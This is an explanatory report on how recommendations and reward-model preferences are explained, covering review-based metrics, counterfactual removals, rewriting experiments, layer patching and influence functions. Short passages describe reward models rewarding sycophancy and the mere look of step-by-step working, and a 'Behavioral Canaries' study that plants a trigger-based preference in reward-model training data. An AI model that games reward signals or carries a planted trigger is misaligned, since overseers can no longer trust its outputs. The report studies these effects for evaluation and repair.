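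### Comparing explanations with what users wrote

Early systems filled in templates, but neural networks that write freely need example texts to learn from. The true reasons behind past recommendations weren't available as text, but shops and travel sites had large collections of reviews, each tied to a user, an item and a rating. Researchers therefore trained models to write the review a user would write, and treated the real review as the correct explanation. They usually scored the output with BLEU or ROUGE, which count the words and phrases it shares with the real review. *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 earlier systems, nearly all of which used one or both of these measures.

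Sani and colleagues reject this practice because it confuses the user's opinion with the system's reasoning. A guest writes a review after staying at a hotel, but the recommender has to choose the hotel before the stay. Models trained on reviews also produce sentences such as "the pool is nice", which don't connect the hotel to anything the user wanted.

In their alternative, FIRE, a language model extracts users' needs and items' features from past reviews. A recommender uses these named inputs to predict whether a user's opinion of an item will be positive, neutral or negative. FIRE then identifies the most influential inputs with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs according to how much each contributed. A language model turns these into an explanation. FIRE predicted opinions about as accurately as systems with uninterpretable inputs.

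The explanations thus start from an estimate of what drove the prediction, which a user's review can't provide. But Sani and colleagues' main test of alignment compares the needs and features in each explanation with those in the user's review. On hotel data, FIRE matched the user's need 56% of the time and the item's feature 24% of the time. A faithful explanation could fail this test, since the guest may write about something that played no part in the prediction.

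They also count an explanation as a failure if it mentions no feature of the item. But when the most influential inputs all concern the user, leaving out the item's features may be faithful.

Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, kept reviews as the standard but checked the content more carefully. For five categories of Amazon products, they used a language model to split each review into single statements, such as an opinion about a sweater's design, and to discard text that explained nothing. A fixed template then combined the statements into a reference explanation. They compared six models' explanations with these references using three measures:

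- **BERTScore** matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. The six models scored between 0.81 and 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match.
- **Statement precision** is the share of statements in the generated explanation that the reference supports, as judged by a language model. It ranged from 4.38% to 32.88%.
- **Statement recall** is the share of statements in the reference that the generated explanation supports. It ranged from 0.27% to 29.86%.

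The same text can score high on BERTScore and low on the other two. Take this invented pair:

- Reference: "The user would like these shoes because the soles are soft. However, they may dislike that the laces look cheap."
- Generated: "The user would like these shoes because the laces are soft. However, they may dislike that the soles look cheap."

The two texts use the same words, so BERTScore would be high. But neither text supports either of the other's statements, so precision and recall are both zero. In the study, the shared template would also make the texts look alike. In a simpler example from Sani and colleagues, a scrambled sentence ending "spacious city view love I" gets a BERTScore of 0.94 when compared with a normal sentence about liking the rooms and the view.

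The measures also rank the models differently. XRec, which uses the language model Llama 2, was among the lowest on text similarity but had the highest precision in four of the five categories. When Kabongo and Guigue checked support with a different kind of model, scores were again low, but the ranking changed.

The study checks whether explanations match what one user wrote about one product, so the 67 to 96% of statements that the review doesn't support aren't necessarily false. The soles may well be soft even if this buyer's review didn't mention them. This comparison provides strong evidence against using BERTScore to judge content. It doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful, because the study doesn't compare them with how the recommender reached its prediction.

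An explanation can also be true of the item but wrong for the user. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Factual Correctness*, describe someone who likes warm, funny films and gets a recommendation for a prison drama. The drama has themes of hope that might appeal to this viewer, but the explanation praises its realistic suffering. Wang and Liu call such explanations preference-inconsistent and measure them separately from factual errors:

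factual error rate = features the item doesn't have ÷ features in the explanation

preference error rate = features the user shows no sign of liking ÷ features in the explanation

A feature counts as liked if the user has praised it in past reviews, or if it is similar enough in meaning to features they have praised. On book data, a system called G-Refer had a factual error rate of 11.2% but a preference error rate of 45.5%. The figures for restaurants and other local businesses were 18.6% and 55.2%, so in both cases checking facts alone would have missed most of the preference errors.

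Wang and Liu's own system, PURE, chooses the facts before a language model writes the explanation. It looks for specific connections between the item and the user's history that fit the user's tastes. Its preference error rates were 16.8% for books and 12.1% for local businesses. People comparing pairs of explanations agreed with the measure about which one fitted the user better in 74.5 to 84.2% of cases, depending on the dataset. PURE has an advantage on this test because it selects facts by their similarity to the user's past interests, which is close to what the test measures.

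Selecting reasons this way could make explanations less faithful. If the recommender suggested the prison drama because the user once watched several grim films, PURE might leave that out in favour of the theme of hope. The user would get a true and welcome reason that had nothing to do with the recommendation. A low preference error rate is therefore no evidence about the recommender. (The danger is an inference from the method, not a result that Wang and Liu report.)

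### Removing what the explanation names

In the invented example of Joe, removing one film from his history changed his recommendation. With real recommenders, it often takes many more removals. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods for choosing which films to remove from a user's history, using data from the film site MovieLens. Films were removed until the top recommendation fell out of the top five, and a method failed if this took more than 50 removals.

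| Method | Success rate | Average films removed |
|---|---|---|
| ACCENT | 99% | 10.4 |
| SPINRec | 100% | 12.3 |
| Cosine similarity | 96% | 16.2 |
| LIME-RS | 84% | 18.5 |
| SHAP | 76% | 20.8 |

This comparison covers five of the seven methods. It tests them against the recommender, because removing the films that a method selects must change the recommendation. LIME-RS, which builds its explanations from the recommender's scores, did poorly. Cosine similarity picks films that resemble the recommended one without using the recommender's own process, yet it succeeded more often than LIME-RS and with fewer removals. Using the recommender's scores to build an explanation therefore doesn't guarantee a more faithful one.

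A list of ten or twenty films is hard to read, and at most 7% of the successful lists had fewer than three films, so Cahlik and colleagues had language models summarize the lists. They gave the model samples of up to 20 films from the removed set and 20 from the rest of the user's history, with only their genres and years. The model then wrote a short reason, such as "(Because you watched) comedy and drama films from 1990s".

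Correctness is the share of removed films that fit the description, and informativeness is that share minus the share of remaining films that fit. The comedy and drama summary had a correctness of 0.53 and an informativeness of 0.08. It fitted about 53% of the removed films and 45% of the remaining ones, so it hardly separated the films that mattered from those that didn't. A summary about comedies from the 1980s and 1990s had an informativeness of −0.20, so it fitted a larger share of the remaining films than of the removed ones.

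Tuning the language models with direct preference optimization (DPO) improved the summaries in most cases. The training used pairs of alternative summaries that language models had been prompted to score for correctness, informativeness and style. With ACCENT's lists, correctness rose from 0.38–0.43 to 0.40–0.49, depending on the language model, and informativeness rose from 0.16–0.18 to 0.18–0.21. But tuning sometimes made the writing worse. In one setting with LIME-RS, correctness rose from 0.32 to 0.52 while the score for linguistic quality fell from 0.86 to 0.59.

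The best average informativeness in the study was only 0.22. Cahlik and colleagues conclude that summaries can make the lists easier to understand without losing their causal basis, but these numbers suggest that much of it is lost. Removing the listed films changed the recommendation, which is good evidence that those films mattered together. The correctness score measures only whether the summary describes the list. To test the summary itself, researchers would have to remove every film that fits it, such as all the comedies and dramas from the 1990s, and run the recommender again.

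### When the explanation is part of the prediction

*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) presents RecPIE, a recommender that, unlike most of these systems, uses its explanations to make its recommendations. For each user and place on Google Maps, a language model writes one reason why the user might like the place and one why they might not. Another model turns both texts into vectors, and the recommender combines these with vectors for the user, the place and the user's past visits to predict a rating.

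The language model then gets a reward that depends only on the accuracy of the prediction:

reward = 1 / (1 + size of the error)

The reward is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0.5 for an error of one unit. Training alternates between teaching the language model to write explanations that improve predictions and teaching the recommender to use those explanations better.

RecPIE reduced the average size of the error by 3.6% compared with the best of 21 other systems, and improved two other measures by 3.3% and 1.7%. With only a quarter of the training data, it still beat the strongest competitors trained on all of it. Asking the language model to summarize the user's history instead of giving reasons made the predictions slightly worse. These results are good evidence against the common belief that explanations necessarily make recommendations less accurate.

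An explanation can improve a prediction without being faithful. The recommender might benefit from a pattern in the explanation's wording that has little to do with its meaning, much as a concept score can carry information that its label doesn't describe. The recommender also has other inputs that the explanation may not describe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that useful explanations may not be faithful, and test for faithfulness separately.

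The most direct test in the RecPIE paper removed from the user's history a place that the explanation mentioned, measured how much the predicted rating changed, and then did the same with a randomly chosen place that the explanation didn't mention. On average, removing a mentioned place changed RecPIE's prediction 1.71 times as much as removing an unmentioned one, compared with 1.04 to 1.49 times for four other systems. This tests the recommender itself, and it shows that the places named in the explanations tend to matter more than the others.

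The ratio doesn't show how much the mentioned places matter. If removing an unmentioned place changed the rating by 0.010 and removing a mentioned one changed it by 0.017, the ratio would be 1.7, but both changes might be too small to affect what the user sees. Wang and colleagues also left the explanation unchanged when they removed a place. RecPIE reads the explanation too, so the removed place could still influence the prediction through the text. The test doesn't measure that influence, even though using explanations to make predictions is what makes RecPIE different.

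A second test replaced one place in the history with a place that someone else had visited, and generated a new explanation. In RecPIE, larger changes in the explanation went with larger changes in the prediction, with a correlation of 0.80. A competitor called TallRec did equally well. Some correlation is expected in RecPIE, because the new explanation feeds into the new prediction. The result also doesn't show that either explanation gives the right reason.

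Wang and colleagues cite good accuracy on new users and places as further support, but they note that accuracy alone doesn't establish faithfulness. They also call a match between an explanation and the user's own reasons "user-side faithfulness", which other researchers call plausibility. One such check used four hand-picked cases with obvious reasons, such as recommending a Japanese restaurant to someone who had visited two others. All five systems named at least one of the relevant places in every case, so the check couldn't distinguish between them. It also compared the explanations with common sense, not with what the recommender used.

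One of RecPIE's explanations recommends a coffee shop for its community events and local character, and mentions a patisserie the user had visited. Removing the patisserie from the history tests whether that visit mattered, but not whether the community events did. Because the explanation is an input, researchers could test this directly by deleting the events from the text, leaving the history alone, and checking whether the predicted rating falls. None of the faithfulness tests that Wang and colleagues report does this. The same kind of edit should work on a language model that writes out its reasons before answering, since those reasons become part of the text it uses to produce the answer. (This comparison is an inference.)

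## Rewriting experiments: which features of an answer a reward model rewards

The kind of edit that would test RecPIE's written reasons can also test a reward model. A developer who suspects that the model favours confident answers can rewrite an answer to sound less confident and check whether its score falls.

Removing a film from a user's history leaves the other films unchanged, but rewriting an answer to change one feature can change others too. A confident tone, for example, depends on wording throughout the answer, so a rewrite that removes it may also shorten the answer or correct its spelling.

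Comparing the average scores of existing confident and unconfident answers would be easier than rewriting answers, but the result would be harder to interpret. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that the options people choose between typically differ in many ways at once, so it is generally unclear which difference mattered. If the confident answers also tend to be longer, the comparison mixes the effect of confidence with the effect of length.

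### Two methods from 2024

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) started with pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked. They listed 15 attributes, including harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o rewrote the higher-scored answer to make it worse and the lower-scored one to make it better. The researchers then compared each rewrite with the other original answer to see whether the reward model's preference flipped.

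One of their prompts asks for advice about school exams. When GPT-4o rewrote the preferred answer to be vaguer, that answer's score fell but stayed above the other answer's. When GPT-4o rewrote it to encourage cheating, the preference flipped. The share of pairs whose preference flips when GPT-4o changes an attribute is a global measure of how much that attribute matters.

Jiang and colleagues could partly check this measure because they knew that only one of their three reward models had been trained on a dataset about harmless answers. On that dataset, this model was more sensitive than the other two to harmlessness and related attributes.

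The method can also reveal differences between reward models that prefer the same answer. In one example, two models preferred an answer that declined to give out private information about a phone number. Changing any of five attributes, including assertiveness, flipped the first model's preference, while only changes to sensitivity and informativeness flipped the second's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for its choice.

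But a flip also depends on how far apart the two answers were to begin with. If one answer leads by 0.1 points, almost any harmful change will flip the preference. If it leads by 4 points, a change that costs it 3 points won't. An attribute could therefore look unimportant because the researchers happened to test it on lopsided pairs. (This objection is an inference from the definition.)

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured the change in score instead:

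effect of a feature = average of (score with the feature − score without it), with everything else the same

It is hard to change one feature of an answer while keeping everything else the same. GPT-4o corrects typos even when told to change only the feature. Reber and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o remove the feature, then put it back, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so the correction cancels out.

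The researchers tested this on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, but the difference between the two rewrites is zero, which is the correct effect.

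As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites and from simple averages moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. On real reward models, simple averages gave a much larger effect of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artifact of how people measured it.

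Double rewriting works only if the side effects are the same in both directions. Suppose GPT-4o lengthens an answer whenever it makes it more helpful, and shortens it whenever it makes it less helpful. The two rewrites would then differ in length as well as helpfulness, and the effect of length wouldn't cancel out. The proof that the method works also assumes that side effects change the score by an amount that doesn't depend on the feature. The result is an average over many answers, so it doesn't explain why a particular answer won.

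### Testing features in both directions

In both methods, researchers choose the features in advance, so they can't discover a preference that nobody thought to test. In September 2026, He and colleagues presented RewardExplainer, which trains a small language model to propose features itself. Given a prompt and two answers that the reward model has scored, it works like this:

1. The explainer proposes a feature that might account for the higher score, such as "restates the original equation before solving it".
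2. Another language model checks that the feature is clearly present in the higher-scored answer and weaker or absent in the other, and picks out the phrases that show it.
3. A rewriting model adds the feature to the lower-scored answer and, separately, removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores both rewrites. The feature passes only if adding it raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

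In an example with invented scores, a runner asks which shoes to buy for a first marathon. One answer scores 3.0 and the other 1.0.

| Proposed feature | Added to the lower-scored answer | Removed from the higher-scored answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason for the choice | 1.0 → 1.6 | 3.0 → 2.2 | Passes |
| Uses bullet points | 1.0 → 1.3 | 3.0 → 3.1 | Fails |

Bullet points helped the weaker answer, perhaps because it was muddled, but the better answer did slightly better without them. Testing in only one direction would not have shown this. Testing in both directions also avoids the problem with lopsided pairs, because the preference between the answers doesn't have to flip.

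The results also serve as training data. He and colleagues first taught the explainer to imitate features written by GPT-4o. They then ran the test on 4,000 pairs of answers and used DPO to make the explainer favour the kind of features that had passed over the kind that had failed. Finally, they tested it on 300 new pairs, with three features for each. These are the success rates for a reward model called FsfairX, with a small model called Qwen3-4B as the explainer:

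| Source of the features | Adding works | Removing works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 27.44% | 28.33% | 21.05% |
| GPT-4o | 45.64% | 43.51% | 35.57% |
| Qwen3-4B before training on test results | 45.00% | 42.46% | 32.33% |
| Qwen3-4B after training on test results | 65.33% | 58.55% | 48.44% |

The figure for contrastive explanations may be unfair to Jiang and colleagues. They try all 15 attributes and check which ones flip the preference, whereas He and colleagues had GPT-4o pick three attributes from the list for each pair.

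Training on test results clearly helped, and it also helped with the other two reward models. The gain over GPT-4o was smaller for one of them, RM-Mistral, averaging about 6 percentage points over three training runs.

One feature that passed the test was showing step-by-step working. RM-Mistral scored two wrong answers to a prompt asking for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. It gave 4.8 to an answer that worked step by step to 24, and 2.4 to one that only stated 4. Removing the steps from the first answer lowered its score by 3.6 points, so the reward model was rewarding the appearance of working, even when the working was wrong.

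### Why more than half the features fail

Even the best explainer's features failed more often than they passed when someone changed them in a rewrite. He and colleagues also ran a weaker check, in which a language model read a feature and guessed which answer the reward model had scored higher. For the trained Qwen3-4B explainer, the guess was right 91.56% of the time, so most of the proposed features distinguished the higher-scored answer from the other one.

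Some failures are what we would expect if the explainer named something that merely accompanies the real cause. Others may come from the rewriting. The 48.44% is 436 out of the 900 proposed features, so unless every feature passed the check in step 2, those that didn't must count as failures even though nobody tested them.

The low success rates for adding or removing a feature alone support the same conclusion. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, adding a feature and removing one would each work about half the time. GPT-4o's features worked less often than that in both directions. This could be because untested features were counted as failures, or because some features describe the difference backwards. It can't be because clumsy rewriting lowered every score, since that would make removal look successful more often.

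To check the rewriting, He and colleagues had two language models rate rewrites for 50 pairs on a scale from 1 to 10. The average ratings were between 9.19 and 9.60. No people rated the rewrites, and one of the raters was the model that had done the rewriting.

Their own examples show side effects that these ratings did not reflect. In one, the feature was clarifying where information came from. The rewriting model changed "FM system" to "According to the statement, FM systems", which also corrected the grammar, and the score rose by 1.2 points. In another, the feature was asking which type of wave the user meant. The rewriting model put this question in place of an irrelevant one about waves on the moon. The score rose by 2.5 points, but removing the irrelevant question could account for some of that.

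These errors help a feature pass, so the true success rate could be lower than 48.44% as well as higher. The test also sets no minimum size for the change in score. A rise of 0.001 points counts as much as a rise of 3, although a typical rewrite may move the score by more than 0.001 points for reasons unrelated to the feature.

Two existing ideas could help, though combining them with RewardExplainer is this report's suggestion. Reber and colleagues' second rewrite would cancel out corrections such as the one to "FM system". RecPIE compared removing a place that the explanation mentioned with removing one it didn't. The equivalent test for a reward model would compare the targeted edit with an equally large edit that leaves the feature alone, and count a success only if the targeted edit changes the score more.

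Using the features to repair a reward model gives better evidence that at least some of them matter. A study by He and colleagues collected features that looked like biases, such as adding precise-sounding confidence figures. They inserted these into answers that people had rejected and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. On a test of resistance to such tricks, RM-Mistral's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, while the same amount of ordinary extra training data raised it to 76.2%. FsfairX gained about 3 points more than it did with ordinary data, and a third reward model, from the Skywork family, gained only 0.4 points more. Much of the improvement therefore came from extra training of any kind.

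People may like the same features that a reward model rewards, so finding that it rewards a feature doesn't show that it is wrong to do so. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models' preferences with people's by isolating features such as vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. Across the features studied, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. In a separate analysis, the features correlated positively with the trained models' choices (0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

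### What a regression can tell us

Rewriting tests one feature at a time. *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025, presented at EMNLP) instead explains preferences by fitting a single readable model to many choices. The 12 sources of preferences were people, two reward models and nine versions of language models acting as judges. The questions came from eight domains, including travel, law, food and software.

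Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model, first suggested concepts that might separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones. For each pair, it then gave every relevant concept a value of 1 if the first answer fitted it better, −1 if the second did, and 0 for a tie. The researchers fitted weights that predict the choice:

weight of a concept in a domain = shared weight + adjustment for that domain

chance that the first answer wins = σ(sum of weight × value over all concepts)

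Suppose, with invented numbers, that clarity has a shared weight of 0.4 and an adjustment of 0.2 for legal questions. If two legal answers differ only in clarity, the clearer one has a σ(0.4 + 0.2), or 65%, chance of being preferred. The adjustments matter because a concept's importance can vary by domain. For example, concealing information matters for questions about safety but hardly at all for recipes.

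This is a surrogate, and its accuracy depended on whose choices it was predicting. It predicted 65.5% of people's choices, about as many as the best language-model judge tested. It predicted between 78% and 85% of the language-model judges' choices, but only about 70% of those made by the two reward models, Skywork and QRM. For the reward models, then, the weights describe a surrogate that chooses differently from the original on about three pairs in ten.

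The weights also describe correlations. Calderon and colleagues state plainly that "our method is not causal". In their results, accuracy and factuality are among the top concepts for GPT-4o but get no weight for people. They suggest that non-experts, such as the Reddit users behind much of the data, favour answers that sound expert but can't check whether they are right. That may be so. But the fitting also penalises every weight that isn't zero, which encourages it to keep one of two overlapping concepts and drop the other. If accurate answers also tended to show depth of knowledge, which did get a high weight, the regression could credit depth of knowledge with the effect of accuracy. (The alternative explanation is an inference.)

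Oprea and Bâra (2026) face a similar problem in *Preference learning in shades of gray* when they examine the correlation between answer length and reward. That correlation can't establish that length itself raises the reward.

Calderon and colleagues came closest to a causal test when they asked language models to keep a judge's four most important concepts in mind while answering. The judge then compared these answers with ordinary ones. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with four random concepts.

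| Judge | Model writing the answers | Win rate with top concepts | Win rate with random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | 85.9% | 65.1% |
| QRM | GPT-4o-mini | 55.1% | 44.1% |
| QRM | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.1% | 36.0% |

The top concepts did better than the random ones every time, which is good evidence that they matter as a group. But they barely helped against ordinary answers when QRM scored the answers. The experiment also doesn't show which of the four concepts caused the improvement, because the answers changed in all four respects and probably in others.

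### Changing layers instead of words

Researchers can also intervene inside a model. In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) did this with the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and a version trained further to follow instructions. The experiment was on the language model itself, not a reward model.

Chaudhury took 80 pairs of answers in which people had marked one as better, and measured how strongly the base model favoured the better one:

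margin = log(probability of the better answer) − log(probability of the worse answer)

Both models then processed the same text. At one of the 16 layers, Chaudhury replaced the base model's internal numbers with the tuned model's, let the rest of the base model run, and measured the margin again. Chaudhury repeated this for each layer, and replacing the numbers at the middle layers raised the margin most. Inserting random numbers had almost no effect.

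This intervention gives causal evidence about where in the network a change makes the base model favour the better answers, but not about whether the model favours them because they are polite, safe or long. The effect also needn't come from preference tuning, since any of the training that separates the two versions could have caused it. Chaudhury's text says the second version was produced by supervised fine-tuning, while a figure labels it as tuned with DPO.

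Even the claim about location is shaky. When Chaudhury did the reverse and put the base model's numbers into the tuned model, the margin barely changed. If the preference depended on a single middle layer, this swap should have weakened it. Chaudhury also fitted a regression to find the layers where a larger difference between the two models predicts a larger gain. Only layer 8 had a nonzero weight, and it was negative, so larger differences there went with smaller gains.

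An intervention inside a model is more informative when researchers can name what they changed. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a way to find features inside a Skywork reward model that respond to formatting, such as list markers and headings. Intervening on the same features in five other reward models improved their accuracy on a set of hard comparisons by up to 28.4%, but reduced it on easy ones. These results support the claim that formatting affects the scores, which is more specific than anything researchers can conclude from swapping a whole layer.

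### From the reward model to the tuned model

All the rewriting experiments explain reward models, but people who use a chatbot never interact directly with one. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivities carry over to a language model trained with it.

A gap is likely because the result of training depends on what the starting model tended to write as well as on the reward. If all its answers are already equally polite, for example, a reward for politeness can't favor one over another.

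*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) directly measures the gap between a reward model's preference and that of the language model trained on its rewards. The experiment altered the reward model's training data to favor a certain kind of answer whenever a document contained a trigger. The trigger then raised the reward model's score for such answers by 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another. In the language model, the effect was only about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17% to 23% as large. The paper attributes this to the limit on how far training can move the language model from its starting point.

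The ratio compares a difference in reward with a measure of the tuned model's behaviour, so it shouldn't be treated as a general conversion rate. It also comes from only one kind of planted preference. But it shows that a strong preference in a reward model can become a weak one in the language model.

Other planted preferences do reach the tuned model, as the gender stereotypes did in the experiment by Gaebler and colleagues. Their work on sycophancy is also good evidence that the reward affects the tuned model. They trained a separate model for each size of penalty and used the same extra examples each time, so the training data differed only in which answers the reward had selected. Differences in the models' sycophancy could therefore be traced to the reward.

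Several studies address the question less directly by asking whether better reward models produce better language models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier papers that found they don't always. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists benchmark scores for eight strong reward models, along with the results of the language models trained with them. The benchmark scores range from 55.5 to 68.5, but the language models' results range only from 59.5 to 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the language model with the best result.

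The choice of benchmark matters too. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports the results of training the same language model with 17 different reward models. The reward models' accuracy on one benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in those results, while their accuracy on another, designed to test cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.

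The most relevant result for explanations is in *R-Align* (2026), which studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, how often a reward model picked the right answer had a correlation of only 0.37 with the performance of the language model trained on it. A score that also took the quality of the reasons into account had a correlation of 0.95. Language models trained on two reward models that make the same choices can therefore perform very differently, and the reward models' reasons may help to show which is better for training. All of these studies measure overall performance, though, and a language model could perform well without having learned any particular preference from its reward model.

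A reward model and a tuned model can also share a preference that neither passed to the other. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some biases in reward models to the language models they started from. If a developer builds the reward model and the tuned model from the same starting model, both could inherit the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns of a related problem, in which a reward model gives inflated scores to text in the style of its own starting model.

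Research on recommenders has run into the same gap between a preference and whatever stands in for it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences*, consider a system that infers a user's liking for jazz from purchases, ratings or a profile written by a language model. Explaining the purchases might reveal that price matters, which is a fact about buying and says little about jazz. In their notation, each stand-in's explanation has two parts:

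weight that the stand-in gives a feature = scale × weight in the real preference + the stand-in's own bias

One stand-in can't separate the two parts. With several, the median gives the right answer if more than half are free of bias for that feature. If three stand-ins on the same scale give price weights of 0, 0 and 0.6, for instance, the median is 0. But Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee the right answer once half or more may be biased, and agreement between the stand-ins doesn't show that they are unbiased. Applied to reward models, this means that finding the same sensitivity in five of them wouldn't prove that people have it too, since all five might have inherited it. (The application is an inference.)

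For a tuned language model, a stand-in is often unnecessary, because researchers can run the rewriting test on the model itself. They can take an answer that recommends Brooks and change only the name, to Nike. A brand name is one of the few features they can change with almost no side effects. If the reward model scores the two versions equally, it has no preference for Brooks in that answer. The tuned model may still have one, in which case it would assign the Brooks version a higher probability. Comparing that difference in probability with the starting model's would show how much of the preference came from tuning.

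## Training evidence: where a preference came from

Comparing a tuned model with its starting model can show how much of its preference for Brooks came from tuning, but not which training examples produced it. To find those, researchers could remove some examples, train the model again and see whether the preference disappears. Researchers have explained recommendations this way for about 20 years, though with far fewer examples to remove.

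### Removing one rating at a time

In 2005 Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney explained recommendations from LIBRA, a book recommender, by listing which of the user's ratings had most influenced each one. To measure a rating's influence, the system removed it, recomputed the recommended book's score and took the difference. It then rescaled the differences to between −100 and 100.

Suppose a novel scores 8.0 for a user. Without the user's rating of a thriller, the novel would score 7.5, so that rating has a positive influence. Without their rating of a cookbook, it would score 8.1, so that rating has a small negative influence.

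These numbers come from rerunning the recommender, so they are much better evidence of why it recommended the novel than a justification such as "It is a funny comedy." But they don't show whether removing any one rating would have changed the recommendation. If the second-best book scored 7.0, the novel would have stayed first without the thriller rating, but the user couldn't tell that from a rescaled influence of 80.

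### The smallest set that changes the recommendation

*PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) searches for the smallest set of a user's actions whose removal would change the top recommendation. In the paper's example, a shopper's top recommendation is a backpack after they buy hiking shoes, review a camera and rate a power bank. Without those three actions, it would have been an iPad.

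PRINCE works with recommenders that run personalized PageRank on a network linking users, products, reviews and categories. Personalized PageRank models a walker who starts at the shopper and follows links at random, with a 15% chance at each step of jumping back to the shopper. The system recommends the product where the walker spends the most time, excluding products the shopper has already interacted with.

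A shopper with 20 actions has over a million possible sets to check. PRINCE avoids checking them because the backpack's lead over a rival is a sum with one term per action, apart from a scale factor that doesn't affect which item wins:

lead = sum over actions of link weight × (closeness to the backpack − closeness to the rival)

Removing an action deletes its term and leaves the others in proportion. PRINCE can therefore remove the largest terms first until the lead is gone, repeat this for each rival, and keep the smallest set it finds. These numbers are invented:

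| Action | Adds to lead over the iPad | Adds to lead over a tent |
|---|---|---|
| Bought hiking shoes | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Reviewed a camera | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Rated a power bank | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Total | 0.06 | 0.03 |

PRINCE would have to remove both the shoes and the camera to put the iPad ahead. Removing the camera alone puts the tent ahead, so the camera is the explanation.

Ghazimatin and colleagues tested this on users with between 10 and 100 actions each. When the rivals came from the user's top five items, the smallest set averaged 3.41 actions on Amazon data and 1.66 on data from Goodreads, a book review site. A simpler method, which removes whatever contributes most to the recommended item's own score, averaged 4.62 and 2.19 actions.

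One example shows why the simpler method does worse. The system recommended a baby stroller to an Amazon user. PRINCE found that removing one action, a high rating for a nursery storage unit, would replace the stroller with a Chromecast, a device for streaming video. The simpler method first removed the user's rating and review of a men's hair paste, then the rating of the storage unit, and the stroller still ranked first. It had to remove two more actions before the recommendation changed. The way the terms add up suggests that the hair paste contributed more to the Chromecast's score than to the stroller's, so removing it increased the stroller's lead. An action can contribute a lot to an item's score without being a reason why that item won.

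The size of the set also depends on which rivals count. On the Amazon data, its average size fell from 5.09 actions when the rivals came from the top three items to 1.80 when they came from the top twenty. So "Why the backpack?" means "Why the backpack rather than one of these rivals?", and the same goes for Brooks.

PRINCE leaves out other people's actions, although they also shape the network. Ghazimatin and colleagues exclude them because users can't change what other people did and shouldn't see it. That restriction makes sense in a shop, but it would usually leave a chatbot with nothing to show, because the runner who asks about shoes supplied none of the comparisons that trained the model.

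### Estimating a removal without retraining

PRINCE's shortcut depends on the way PageRank scores add up. For trained models, the exact way to measure an example's effect is to remove the example and retrain, which is too slow to repeat for every example. Influence functions estimate this effect without retraining. Statisticians developed them decades ago, and Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017.

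Training adjusts a model's parameters until the average loss is as small as possible. At that point the examples' pulls on the parameters cancel out. Taking one example away removes its pull, and the parameters settle somewhere slightly different. How far they move depends on how sharply the loss curves around the minimum. For a dataset of n examples:

estimated change in score = (1/n) × slope of the score × (curvature of the loss)⁻¹ × slope of the removed example's loss

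The simplest case is a model with one parameter, which predicts a film's rating as the average of the film's existing ratings. Five people rate the film 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, which average 3.4. With squared error (halved for convenience), the curvature is 1, the slope of the score is 1, and the slope of the last person's loss is 3.4 − 1 = 2.4. The formula estimates that removing this person's rating would raise the average by 2.4/5, or 0.48. The true change is 0.6, because the other four ratings average 4. With 1,000 ratings, the estimate would be off by about 0.1%.

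ACCENT uses influence functions to choose which films to remove, and it needed the fewest removals in Cahlik and colleagues' comparison of film explanations. Adding up estimates for single films can give wrong results when the films overlap, as can removing one film at a time.

A reward model learns from pairs of answers, so the thing to remove is a comparison. The Bradley–Terry loss makes the strength of each comparison's pull easy to work out (this follows from the formula):

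strength of pull = 1 − predicted chance that the judge picks the chosen answer

The strength is 0.5 if the reward model scores the two answers equally, about 0.12 if it already scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, and about 0.88 if it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher. Comparisons that contradict what the model has learned from the rest of the data therefore have the greatest strength. They affect the score of an answer about Brooks only if they change parameters that the score depends on.

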